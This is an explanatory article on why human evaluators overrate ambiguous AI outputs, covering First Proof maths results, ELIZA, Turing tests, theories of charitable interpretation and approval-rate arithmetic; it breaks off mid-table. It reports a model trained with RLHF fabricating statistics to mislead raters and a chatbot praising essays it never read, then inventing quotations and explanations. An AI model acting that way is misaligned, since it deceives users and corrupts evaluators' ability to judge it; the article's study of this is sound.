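# How human evaluators read competence into ambiguous AI outputs

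## What it means to overrate an AI answer, and how it is measured

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system produces. These evaluators, or raters, may be paid annotators, experts in a field, or ordinary users who click on the better of two replies. Developers use their verdicts to compare models, to train them, and to support claims about what the models can do. An evaluator overrates an answer by crediting it with more correctness than it has, or by crediting the system behind it with more understanding than it has. One version of this mistake is the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which people read more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted. Evaluators also make the reverse mistake when they mark good work as wrong or miss an ability that a system has.

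Specialists also overrate AI answers. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had solved but not published solutions to, and gave AI developers and others about a week to attempt them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted the proofs on 14 February. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had believed one of the six, its proof for problem 2, was likely correct, but now believed it was wrong after the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

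The people who first approved that proof were not careless, since they had feedback from expert mathematicians and knew that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. The problem was also within reach of AI. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Google DeepMind system solved problem 2, and the experts consulted all agreed that it had. OpenAI still stood by five of its own proofs. The bad proof was hard to pick out in large part because it came from a capable system and sat among good ones.

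### Open meaning and hidden correctness

An output can be ambiguous to an evaluator in two ways. It may have more than one possible reading, and be correct on one but wrong on another. Or its meaning may be clear, but that particular evaluator can't tell from the text whether it is correct.

In the second round of First Proof, in June 2026, four AI systems attempted ten new problems and specialists refereed the proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that one solution in topology used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, which left its meaning open. The referees took the word to refer to a condition in the problem statement, and on that reading they found the proof mathematically correct. This is charitable interpretation, which means choosing the reading of an unclear answer that makes it sensible or correct. The referees were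 very probably right about the meaning, but they had to supply it themselves, and a verdict of "correct" alone would not show that.

Evaluators can also read an answer uncharitably. In the first round, one version of Google's system interpreted the technical term "slice filtration" in an archaic sense. Experts conceded that the question was ambiguous but classed the solution as a misinterpretation, and Feng and colleagues report that the experts did not check whether its mathematics was correct.

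Correctness can also be hidden in a clearly written answer. Another solution from the June round tried to prove that a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. It cited a theorem as holding everywhere, when the theorem holds only almost everywhere, that is, outside a negligible set of exceptions. The sentence was clear, but it was wrong on exactly the point that made the problem difficult. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, describes this as a common pattern in the first round, where a proof would cite a result as stronger than it is or contain a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

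People can overrate an AI answer even when the question involves no advanced mathematics. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an AI answer about a passage of several thousand words. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly chose the option that publishers would have more funds. It supported this with what looked like quotations from economic studies, giving figures of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American. The researchers count this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Even if the figures had been genuine, they would have described national economies, not publishers' income. The answer didn't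 explain how the two were connected, and the evaluator seems to have supplied the connection. The same short answer can therefore be both ambiguous and hard to check.

### From one good answer to an ability

An evaluator who approves a wrong answer has misjudged that answer. An evaluator can also judge an answer correctly but conclude too readily that the system can do that kind of task in general. Cognitive scientists guard against this second error by distinguishing performance from competence, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is the underlying ability that would let it do so reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that neither success nor failure on a single test proves whether a system has a capacity.

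*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the gap by testing models on pairs of questions about chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations. On chains of length 4, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a mean accuracy of 98.3% and got both questions right in 97.0% of pairs. At length 1,024, its mean accuracy was 73.1%, and it got both right in only 56.8% of pairs. An evaluator who saw a few short chains would have correctly approved nearly every answer but learned little about how well the model handled longer ones.

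It is debatable whether the failures at great length count against competence. Few people could follow a thousand such links in their heads, and Chomsky's distinction is partly meant to keep limits of memory from being mistaken for limits of knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against holding models to standards that humans would not meet either, a mistake that Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias. Its example is a base model, one trained only to continue text, that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to possible continuations may still show the ability being tested, in which case a reader who looks only at the printed reply would underrate the model.

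### Gold labels

To tell whether an evaluator was wrong, researchers need to compare the evaluator's verdict with a gold label, which is the verdict they treat as true. It may come from tests, experts or a known solution. For the reading questions used by Wen and colleagues, three to five people without a time limit had decided which option was correct. For the programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed all of its unit tests, which are short checks that run the program on a chosen input and inspect the output. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

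Research mathematics has no such easy test. Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 specialists, hid each AI system's identity behind an animal name, and assigned two or three referees to every solution. The referees had four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, and reject. A proof with an error or gap qualified for minor rather than major revisions if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without needing to check the repair. The top two grades counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass.

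They can also be contested. On problem 8 of the first round, five of seven experts judged the Google system's proof correct and two judged it incomplete. Feng and colleagues concluded that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics and differed over how much detail a publishable proof needs. Whether a paper is labeled correct can also depend on whether the label covers every step or only the main conclusions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated checking system, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI. The company's internal review had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

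Reviewers also underrate AI answers. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an apparent error that disappeared when someone checked the typeset source, because extracting the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. Proofs checked by computer still need human review. A program such as Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the statement may not be the one anybody meant to prove. In one 2026 project, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. Any faults in the gold labels carry over into the measured rate of human error.

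### The arithmetic of approval

Three rates, calculated using gold labels, describe how a group of evaluators judges a set of outputs. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that they judge correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that they judge correct. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that they judge correct. A perfect evaluator has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. Someone who approves everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so neither rate is very informative alone. All three rates depend on the threshold a study sets for approval. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators stated their confidence that an output was correct, in steps of 25 points from 0% to 100%, and the study counted anything above 50% as approval.

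Let p be the share of a model's answers that are in fact correct. Then

approval = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, so p = 0.60, and its evaluators have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.45. They approve 54 of the 60 correct answers and 18 of the 40 wrong ones, for an approval rate of 0.72. A second model also gets 60 right, but its errors are more convincing, and the same evaluators approve 65% of them. They now approve 54 correct answers and 26 wrong ones, for an approval rate of 0.80, so the second model looks 8 points better even though it is no more accurate.

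To gain 8 points of approval through accuracy alone, with the evaluators' error rates unchanged, the first model would have to raise its share of correct answers from 60% to about 78%. A modest change in how errors look can therefore be mistaken for a large improvement in accuracy. It also makes approval a worse guide for the user, since a quarter of the first model's approved answers are wrong, compared with almost a third of the second's. The numbers in the example are invented but realistic. For two versions of one model, Wen and colleagues measured false positive rates of 41.0% and 65.1% on their reading questions. They computed these rates only on questions that both versions had got wrong, so the gap could not come from differences in the questions.

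This last precaution matters because TPR and FPR depend on the evaluators, their expertise, the kind of output and the time they have to judge it, so figures from one setting may not carry over to another. Where both rates are known, a researcher can estimate p from the approval rate.

By this formula, the same evaluators can overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.45, approval equals true accuracy when p is about 0.82. Below that, wrongly approved answers outnumber wrongly rejected ones, so the model looks better than it is. Above that, the reverse is true. A model that is right 90% of the time would get an approval rate of 0.855, which makes it look slightly worse than it is.

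### From a rating to a trained model

For many ratings, people choose the better of two answers rather than judge whether an answer is correct. Records of such choices, called preference data, contain a prompt, two or more outputs, and a mark for the output that the rater liked best. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, users submit their own prompts, see the outputs of two models, and pick a winner. Developers use preference data to rank and train models.

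A reward model is trained to predict human ratings. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, which should be higher for outputs that people would rate higher. Developers use it to score new outputs that no person has looked at, because training requires far more judgements than people could supply.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. Developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then adjust the original model over many rounds of producing and scoring outputs so that its outputs score highly. Whether an output is correct, whether a human rater would approve of it, and what score the reward model gives it are separate questions. Training optimizes the score, so it favours correct outputs only to the extent that the score tracks approval and approval tracks correctness.

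When a reader approves a convincing wrong answer, the rating records the verdict but not the reasons for it, and joins thousands of others in a dataset. A model trained on that dataset learns to produce what such readers approve, and its developer may then publicly cite its ratings as evidence of its abilities. Other raters can reduce the effect of the mistake by catching what the first one missed, or increase it if most of them miss the same kind of error.

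## ELIZA and the effect named after it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed its reply on the same typewriter. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what they read when they converse with a machine, rather than a chatbot, though people often call ELIZA the first one. It suits that purpose well because anyone can read its rules and see exactly how much understanding lay behind a reply. The program still runs on an emulator, and *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team restored it using the original code from Weizenbaum's archives.

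### How the program made a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) distinguishes the program, which matched and rearranged text, from its script, a data file that supplied the keywords and phrases for one kind of conversation. The best-known script, DOCTOR, made ELIZA reply roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, mostly by turning the patient's own statements into questions.

A keyword could have a rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but "everybody" ranks higher, so ELIZA might reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who say "everybody" usually have a specific person or event in mind. The script therefore contained a little knowledge about people, all of which came from him. "Computer" had a rank of 50, far above ordinary conversational words, and a user who mentioned computers could expect the question "Do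 computers worry you".

Every keyword with rules of its own had at least one decomposition rule, a pattern that split a sentence into parts. Each pattern had reassembly rules, which built a reply from the parts. For example, the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserts the third part, without using its meaning, to give "What makes you think I hate you".

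Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* includes the whole DOCTOR script, so a reader can trace how the program processed a sentence from his sample conversation. The user typed, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program scanned from left to right, found no keyword before the comma, and deleted "Well". It then reached "my", a keyword of rank 2, and replaced it with "your" as the script specified. It also changed "me" to "you", a simple substitution. The result was "your boyfriend made you come here", and "my" was the only keyword found.

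The first pattern for "my" required a later word tagged "family". The script gave that tag to "mother", "father", "wife" and several others but not to "boyfriend", so the pattern failed. The next pattern, (0 YOUR 0), matches any text containing "your". It split the sentence into an empty part, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here". The first reassembly rule was (YOUR 3), so ELIZA printed "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The same steps would have turned "My car is a Tuesday" into "YOUR CAR IS A TUESDAY". The next sentence to match the pattern would get the next rule, "WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR" followed by the user's words, which kept the program from repeating itself too soon.

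Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword, the program also built a second reply from the sentence and stored it. Twelve messages after mentioning her boyfriend, the user typed only "Bullies", which contains no keyword. ELIZA often responded to such messages with a stock remark like "Please go on", but this time a counter let it print a stored reply instead, a question about whether there was a connection with "THE FACT THAT YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The user had just been talking about her father, so the question reads like a therapist's insight into a pattern in her life, but the program used it because it was the oldest reply in the queue.

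In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told readers who had found the conversation smooth that any continuity they saw in it was an illusion, except in ELIZA's last reply. Each of the program's other replies depended only on the message just before it.

### Why a therapist

In a psychiatric interview, the psychiatrist can act as though he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose rather than that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. A travel agent who gave the same reply would seem incompetent. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient makes this assumption, and that it helps the patient feel understood whether or not it is true. Casting the program as a psychiatrist also spared Weizenbaum from storing facts about the world in it.

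Weizenbaum expected the illusion of understanding to have limits. He thought people keep their impression of a conversational partner as long as they can interpret the replies to fit it. A puzzling reply may even improve the impression, because the person thinks of a clever reason for it. When there are too many of these explanations, or they contradict each other, the person decides that the partner is less smart than he seemed.

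According to Weizenbaum, a new DOCTOR user also had to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend to be talking to one, and never leave that role. The replies quickly got worse when users left it. ELIZA's apparent understanding therefore depended partly on how well the user played a patient.

### What people saw in ELIZA

The only evidence in the 1966 paper that anyone took ELIZA for a person is one sentence, in which Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that the program was not human. He called this a striking form of Turing's test, proposed in 1950 by the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. But he didn't want people to treat the program as a serious candidate for that test, and *Who are you?* (2026) notes that he objected when they did.

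The best-known story appeared the following year. Weizenbaum's secretary had long watched him work on the program and one day asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. He also wrote that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine".

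Weizenbaum later used much stronger language. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". By then he was also reacting to experts. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *The ELIZA Effect* recounts that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby promoted the program as a possible therapeutic tool, and that the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of computer terminals offering psychotherapy. Weizenbaum thought that work requiring human compassion should not be automated. His objection would apply even if such a program helped patients, and Colby's hope didn't require the program to understand anyone.

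In *The Second Self* (1984), the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularized the term "ELIZA effect", described some users who did all they could to trick ELIZA and expose it as a mere machine. Many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse it. Turkle thought they wanted to preserve the illusion that ELIZA could respond to them. People who use a system this way mostly see its better answers and learn little about where it fails.

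The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995) is the source of the narrow definition of the effect, as reading unwarranted understanding into a computer's words. His example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" when a customer has finished. Someone naive might take this for gratitude, without mistaking the machine for a person, but the machine is only displaying a preset string. Calling this a mistake requires knowing how the machine produces the words.

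### Deception or play

These early reports are anecdotes. Weizenbaum doesn't say how many subjects were hard to convince, what he had told them beforehand, or how long they held out. He had no comparison group using a worse script. He knew such a comparison would be valuable, and in the 1966 paper he asks how one might degrade ELIZA's performance step by step to find the point where people stop believing in it.

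The secretary's request is especially weak evidence for an illusion of understanding. She wanted privacy from her employer, and people also want privacy when they write in a diary. The story has also changed in the retelling. In Richard Wallace's version, quoted on a Seton Hill University page, the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the logs of all the conversations. Wallace presents the story as showing that a simple program easily deceived a naive user. Weizenbaum's 1967 account mentions neither logs nor outrage.

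His daughter Miriam Weizenbaum objects to the story for another reason. She told 99% Invisible that it had always sounded "soaked in arrogance" to her. She argued that her father treated the secretary's behaviour as evidence of stupidity and missed how much a person might need an outlet for her feelings. On this reading, the secretary may well have found the exchange meaningful, but she needn't have misunderstood what the machine was.

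Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media at the University of California, Santa Cruz, doubts that users were deceived for long. In a 2008 essay he called the illusion paper-thin and argued that long sessions usually turn into play, with users either trying to make the program say something ridiculous or helping it stay coherent. Turkle describes much the same behaviour. The instructions for DOCTOR support his view, since users were asked to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and someone who pretends on request has not been fooled.

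But play doesn't explain why some subjects resisted being told that ELIZA was a program, if Weizenbaum reported them accurately. A person can also play along and still overestimate the program. One commenter on the 99% Invisible episode remembered finding ELIZA on a classroom computer in 1983. Part of him knew that someone had programmed it, yet it "really felt like" the computer understood him. Recollections like this show that the two states can coexist, but not how common either was.

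### ELIZA in controlled Turing tests

Controlled evidence came almost sixty years later, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used ELIZA as a baseline in a series of Turing tests. If judges cannot tell a model from a person, the model may be very convincing, or the test may be too weak to detect any machine. Jones and Bergen explain in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) that including a poor system helps to separate these possibilities, because if judges can spot ELIZA, the test can detect at least some machines.

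In that first study, members of the public chatted online with a single partner and then judged whether it was a person or a machine. The follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), again gave each judge one partner. Jones and Bergen preregistered their predictions that judges would identify ELIZA but would do no better than chance with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In 2025 they moved to a three-party design, closer to Turing's own, in which the judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then chose which was human. The table gives the share of games in which judges took each kind of partner for a human.

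| Test | Partners per judge | ELIZA | Best result for a language model | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One | 22% | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 66% |
| 2024 | One | 22% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
| 2025 | Two | 23% | 73% (GPT-4.5) | Chosen whenever the machine was not |

Most judges identified ELIZA as a machine, so its 1966 rules do not generally fool people who are looking for one. This is some evidence against the stronger versions of the ELIZA story, but not a direct test of them, because these judges were suspicious strangers trying to identify a machine, while DOCTOR's users had agreed to act as patients.

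Still, 22% or 23% seems high for a program with no knowledge, and guessing may explain part of it. In the 2025 design, a judge with no idea which partner is human has an even chance of picking the machine as the human. If judges guessed blindly in 46% of ELIZA's games and were right in the rest, they would pick ELIZA in 23% of them. Verdicts were also noisy in the single-partner tests, where judges took about a third of the real people for machines.

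ELIZA's results relative to other models are harder to explain as guessing. In the 2023 study, ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-3.5, which passed in 20% of games and was then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. It also beat several versions of GPT-4, each given a different prompt. In 2025, it scored about the same as GPT-4o, a far more capable OpenAI model, which won 21% of its games when given no special instructions about how to behave.

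In 2023 the judges most often cited linguistic style (35% of reasons) and social and emotional traits (27%) to explain their decisions, and relied much less on signs of knowledge or reasoning. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* suggests why this favoured ELIZA, whose replies revealed little and so rarely contained factual errors or suspiciously obscure knowledge. ELIZA also lacked the helpful, friendly and wordy manner that people had learned to associate with AI assistants. Some judges thought their partner was too bad to be a current AI model and concluded that it must be an uncooperative person.

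A change of manner had a similarly large effect on strong models. *Who are you?* reports that the results depended strongly on the prompt. In 2025 GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when prompted to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The same model won 36% without that persona.

A journal version of the three-party study appeared in 2026, and PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes its design for general readers. In UC San Diego Today's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". Later in 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* reported a test in Finnish, which its researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges remained undecided. The study fits the earlier results,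 but it was small and had no ELIZA baseline, so it does not show how well the same judges would have detected a poor program.

### Taken for human, or credited with understanding

A Turing test measures whether people think they are talking to a person. The ELIZA effect, as Hofstadter defines it, is crediting a computer with too much understanding. Either can happen without the other, and ELIZA provides examples of both. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a machine but, if he was right about her, treated it as though it understood. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges noticed how little ELIZA could do, and mistook it for a human because its answers were so poor.

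A pass rate of 23% therefore does not measure how often people show the ELIZA effect. Nor does GPT-4.5's 73% mean that judges overrated its understanding, since a model can have real abilities and also pass for a person. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that the test checks whether people think a machine behaves like a human, and that some intelligent behaviour is not humanlike. A machine that does a long sum instantly and correctly shows that it is a machine. As an example of humanlike behaviour that is not intelligent, the book cites the program that won the first Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, in 1991. It misled judges partly by imitating human typing errors.

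Turing may have meant his test to measure how people perceive machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) points out that he knew how easily a machine can seem alive, since he wrote in 1948 about the feeling of playing chess against one. It argues that he chose ordinary people as judges partly because he thought experts were biased in the other direction, and partly because a pass would then mark a change in how the public sees machines. Even if this interpretation is right, the judges' impressions are a poor guide to what a system can do.

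In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a subject can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, and that keeping a conversation going is not enough. He also thought that ELIZA's aim had to change from hiding its misunderstandings to revealing them. By 1967 he had written a new program, also called ELIZA, that could store facts and calculate. When a user told it that a ball had a radius of 10 and asked for the area, it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user said no, the program proposed a sphere, and when the user agreed, it gave the answer as 1256.6359.

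Weizenbaum was willing to say that programs like this one understood what they were told, within the limits of a purpose. The user of the new program had better grounds for crediting it with understanding than DOCTOR's users had, because it stated its assumption before acting on it and gave an answer that anyone could check with the formula for a sphere.

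## How readers fill in the meaning of vague answers

People who found a purpose behind ELIZA's replies were using a habit that serves them well with other people. Speakers leave much unsaid, and listeners fill it in, usually correctly and without noticing. Evaluators do the same with vague AI answers, but they may fill in a meaning that the AI's output didn't have.

### Why charity usually works

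Suppose someone asks whether there is another pint of milk and hears, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." Davies (2000) uses this example to show how easily a competent English speaker gets from the literal remark about a shopping trip to the intended meaning, that the milk has run out and more is coming.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences with his cooperative principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, conversations are usually cooperative to some degree, and each person expects the other's contributions to suit the purpose of the exchange. Grice added more specific maxims, which *Grice's System* lists. They include giving as much information as the exchange requires, having evidence for what one says, being relevant, and avoiding ambiguity. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for an intended meaning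 that is consistent with the maxim. The shopping trip is irrelevant to the milk unless the speaker plans to buy some, so the listener concludes that the speaker does.

The principle of charity is a more general version of this idea. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who must work out an unknown language from only its speakers' behaviour and surroundings. According to Lander University, his maxim was that if a translation makes people assert something startlingly false, the cause is probably a hidden difference of language. Quine's student Donald Davidson held that charity is unavoidable, because interpreters can't work out what a stranger's words mean without assuming that the stranger's beliefs mostly fit together and mostly match the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls these two requirements coherence and correspondence.

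Both accounts assume a speaker who believes something and chose words to convey it. A listener who fills a gap is guessing at what the speaker meant, and the speaker can correct a wrong guess. An evaluator who fills a gap in an AI answer assumes that a particular meaning was already fixed when the model produced the text. If none was, the evaluator supplied the meaning that makes the answer correct.

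### Whether there is a meaning to find

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that any implicit meaning readers find in a language model's text is an illusion they create themselves. People understand each other, they wrote, by keeping track of what the other person knows and intends. Readers do this even when the author is an absent stranger, building a partial picture of that person and using it to interpret the words. They do the same with a language model's text, which in the paper's account has no intention behind it because the model's training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The paper therefore describes coherence as "in the eye of the beholder" and calls the model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together according to probabilities.

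A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models*, supports the second half of the argument. An octopus listens in on messages between two people until it can imitate one of them. It does well at small talk but fails when the other person asks for help fending off a bear, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus lacks meaning only if meaning consists in reference, which it often doesn't. People can recognize a postage stamp made of glass, or one that exists only online, without having seen one before, because they know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. A model that has learned those relations has part of the meaning. Whether it has learned them depends on its internal states, which nobody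 can infer just from knowing that it was trained on text. As evidence, they cite work showing that a text-trained model recovered much of the geometry of colour space, meaning which colours are close to which.

Experiments have since challenged the parrot view. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models tasks resembling invented languages, in which following an instruction's meaning required going against familiar word patterns. Across three families of rules, models shifted in the direction that the meaning predicted. Familiar patterns still influenced them strongly, and the study does not claim that they understand as people do. Such results would not change the argument in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which holds that meaning comes from taking part in a shared practice, which no internal representation can supply, however rich. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language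 Models* (2026) traces the disagreement to theories of meaning, since the parrot argument works only on those that tie meaning to reference and to speakers' intentions.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that when a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true, because the conventions of English give it that meaning regardless of what happens inside the machine. An evaluator can therefore mark a plain statement without settling the philosophical dispute. Vague answers are harder, because convention leaves several readings open and people normally choose between them by asking what the speaker had in mind. Even if Piantadosi and Hill are right that models represent meaning in general, a given model may not have represented anything definite about the point its answer left open.

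The first half of Bender and Gebru's argument, about what readers contribute, is the more useful part for evaluators. Two experiments from long before language models support it, and it doesn't depend on the claim that models have no meaning at all.

### Garfinkel's random counsellor

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel arranged a conversation in which one side's answers had nothing to do with the questions. He described the experiment in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (1959) and included it in his 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology*.

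He recruited ten undergraduates, telling them that a department of psychiatry was exploring new ways to advise people about personal problems. Each student described a serious problem to a supposed trainee counsellor, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The counsellor replied over an intercom from another room. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom, recorded comments in private and plugged it back in for the next question. A table of random numbers had fixed the order of the yes and no answers in advance, and students who asked the same number of questions got the same series.

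Garfinkel printed two transcripts. In one, a Jewish student wondered whether to keep dating a girl who was not Jewish, given his father's unspoken disapproval. In the other, a student who was failing physics wondered whether to change his major. The first nine answers they received were identical (no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no), and each student heard them as advice about his own situation.

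In his ninth question, the first student asked whether he and the girl, if they married, should tell their children about the religious difference or raise them to believe there had never been one. The answer was "no", which didn't specify either option. He said he rather agreed, because the children ought to be told. He had taken "no" as rejecting the option he disliked.

The physics student got conflicting answers. He heard first that he could improve his study habits, and later that he could not develop good enough ones. He also heard that he could get a physics degree, and later that he could not. In the end he concluded that it was "rather foolish" to keep working towards a degree in anything.

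None of the ten had trouble finishing the questions or summing up the advice. When answers clashed, they assumed that the counsellor had since learned more, had changed his mind, or did not know enough about the people involved. Sometimes they reinterpreted their question to fit the answer. They also credited the counsellor with ideas that had appeared only in their own questions. A few suspected a trick, but their suspicions faded when the answers made sense, and were least likely to last when the answers agreed with what they already thought. When Garfinkel told them the truth, all were surprised at how much of the advice they had supplied themselves.

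A reader's feeling that a series of replies makes sense is therefore weak evidence that the replies contain anything. The experiment doesn't show that AI replies are empty, because a language model's reply depends on the question, often in great detail, while the counsellor's answers were independent of the questions by design. The students believed they were talking to a counsellor in training as part of a psychiatry department's research, which gave them good reason to be charitable. And Garfinkel had no comparison group that received real advice, so nobody knows whether students would have found it more sensible than random answers.

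### Forer's personality sketch

Listeners in Garfinkel's experiment supplied reasons for definite replies, whereas *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) tested vague statements. Bertram Forer, a psychologist, gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later he handed each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One described the student as outgoing at some times and reserved at others, which is true of most people.

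On a scale from 0 to 5, 34 of the 39 students gave the sketch a 4 or a 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. The average was about 4.3. They rated the questionnaire even higher, with only one rating below 4. Yet they accepted an average of only 10.2 of the sketch's 13 statements as true, so many rated it highly while rejecting some of its statements. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4.

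Most of the statements were probably true of most of the students. The students mistook statements that were true of nearly everybody for a sign that the test had measured something particular to them. An evaluator can make the same mistake by assuming that an AI system understood the question because every sentence in its answer is true. Forer also concluded that people are misled more when they rate a sketch as a whole than when they judge its statements one at a time.

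Forer's result comes from one class, whose teacher had vouched for the test, and no group received a genuine assessment for comparison. He also chose statements to fit everyone, whereas most AI outputs answer a specific request. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half the participants got flattering predictions and half got unflattering ones. The flattered half rated theirs as more valid, personal, reliable and useful. The study shows that flattery raises such ratings, but because every prediction was invented, it can't show how well people tell a good AI prediction from a bad one.

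*Divination by Prompt* (2026) finds similar habits among people who use the Chinese model DeepSeek to tell fortunes. It attributes the model's reputation for accuracy largely to users who fit general statements to their own lives, remember the correct predictions and forget the wrong ones. Users also tend to post only the successes on social media.

In a 2025 conversation that Stone and Stojnić analyse, the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which to show a literary agent. It called the first "a stunning piece" of emotional clarity without having retrieved the text. The praise was vague enough to fit thousands of essays, which hid the failure. Guinzburg grew suspicious when a later reply left out things she knew were in her piece, and she asked whether the system was really reading her essays. The next reply quoted specific lines, which she could tell at once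 she hadn't written. When she pressed further, the system gave explanations that were also partly false, so asking a model what it meant or did may only produce more text to interpret.

### How a rater grades an unclear answer

To mark an unclear answer against a key, the list of correct answers, a rater has to decide what the answer means and then compare that reading with the key. If the rater already knows the key, it becomes a clue to what the answer meant, and a charitable rater will tend to choose the reading that matches it. The answer is then almost certain to be marked correct.

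A user asks a model whether adding an index to a database will speed up a particular query. An index is a sorted lookup structure, much like the index of a book, that lets the database find certain rows without reading the whole table. The model replies that an index can help, depending on conditions. Anyone can check the true answer by timing the query with and without the index. If the index speeds up the query, a rater notices "can help" and gives credit. If it doesn't, the rater reads "depending on conditions" as a warning that the index might not help here, and still gives credit. Because the reply earns credit either way, the credit doesn't show whether the model could tell the two cases apart.

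Suppose there are 100 such questions, and the true answer is yes for 60 and no for 40. One model gives the vague reply every time. A second answers yes or no and is right on 90. The table gives their scores under three marking rules.

| Marking rule | Vague model | Plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable: credit if any reasonable reading matches the key | 100 | 90 |
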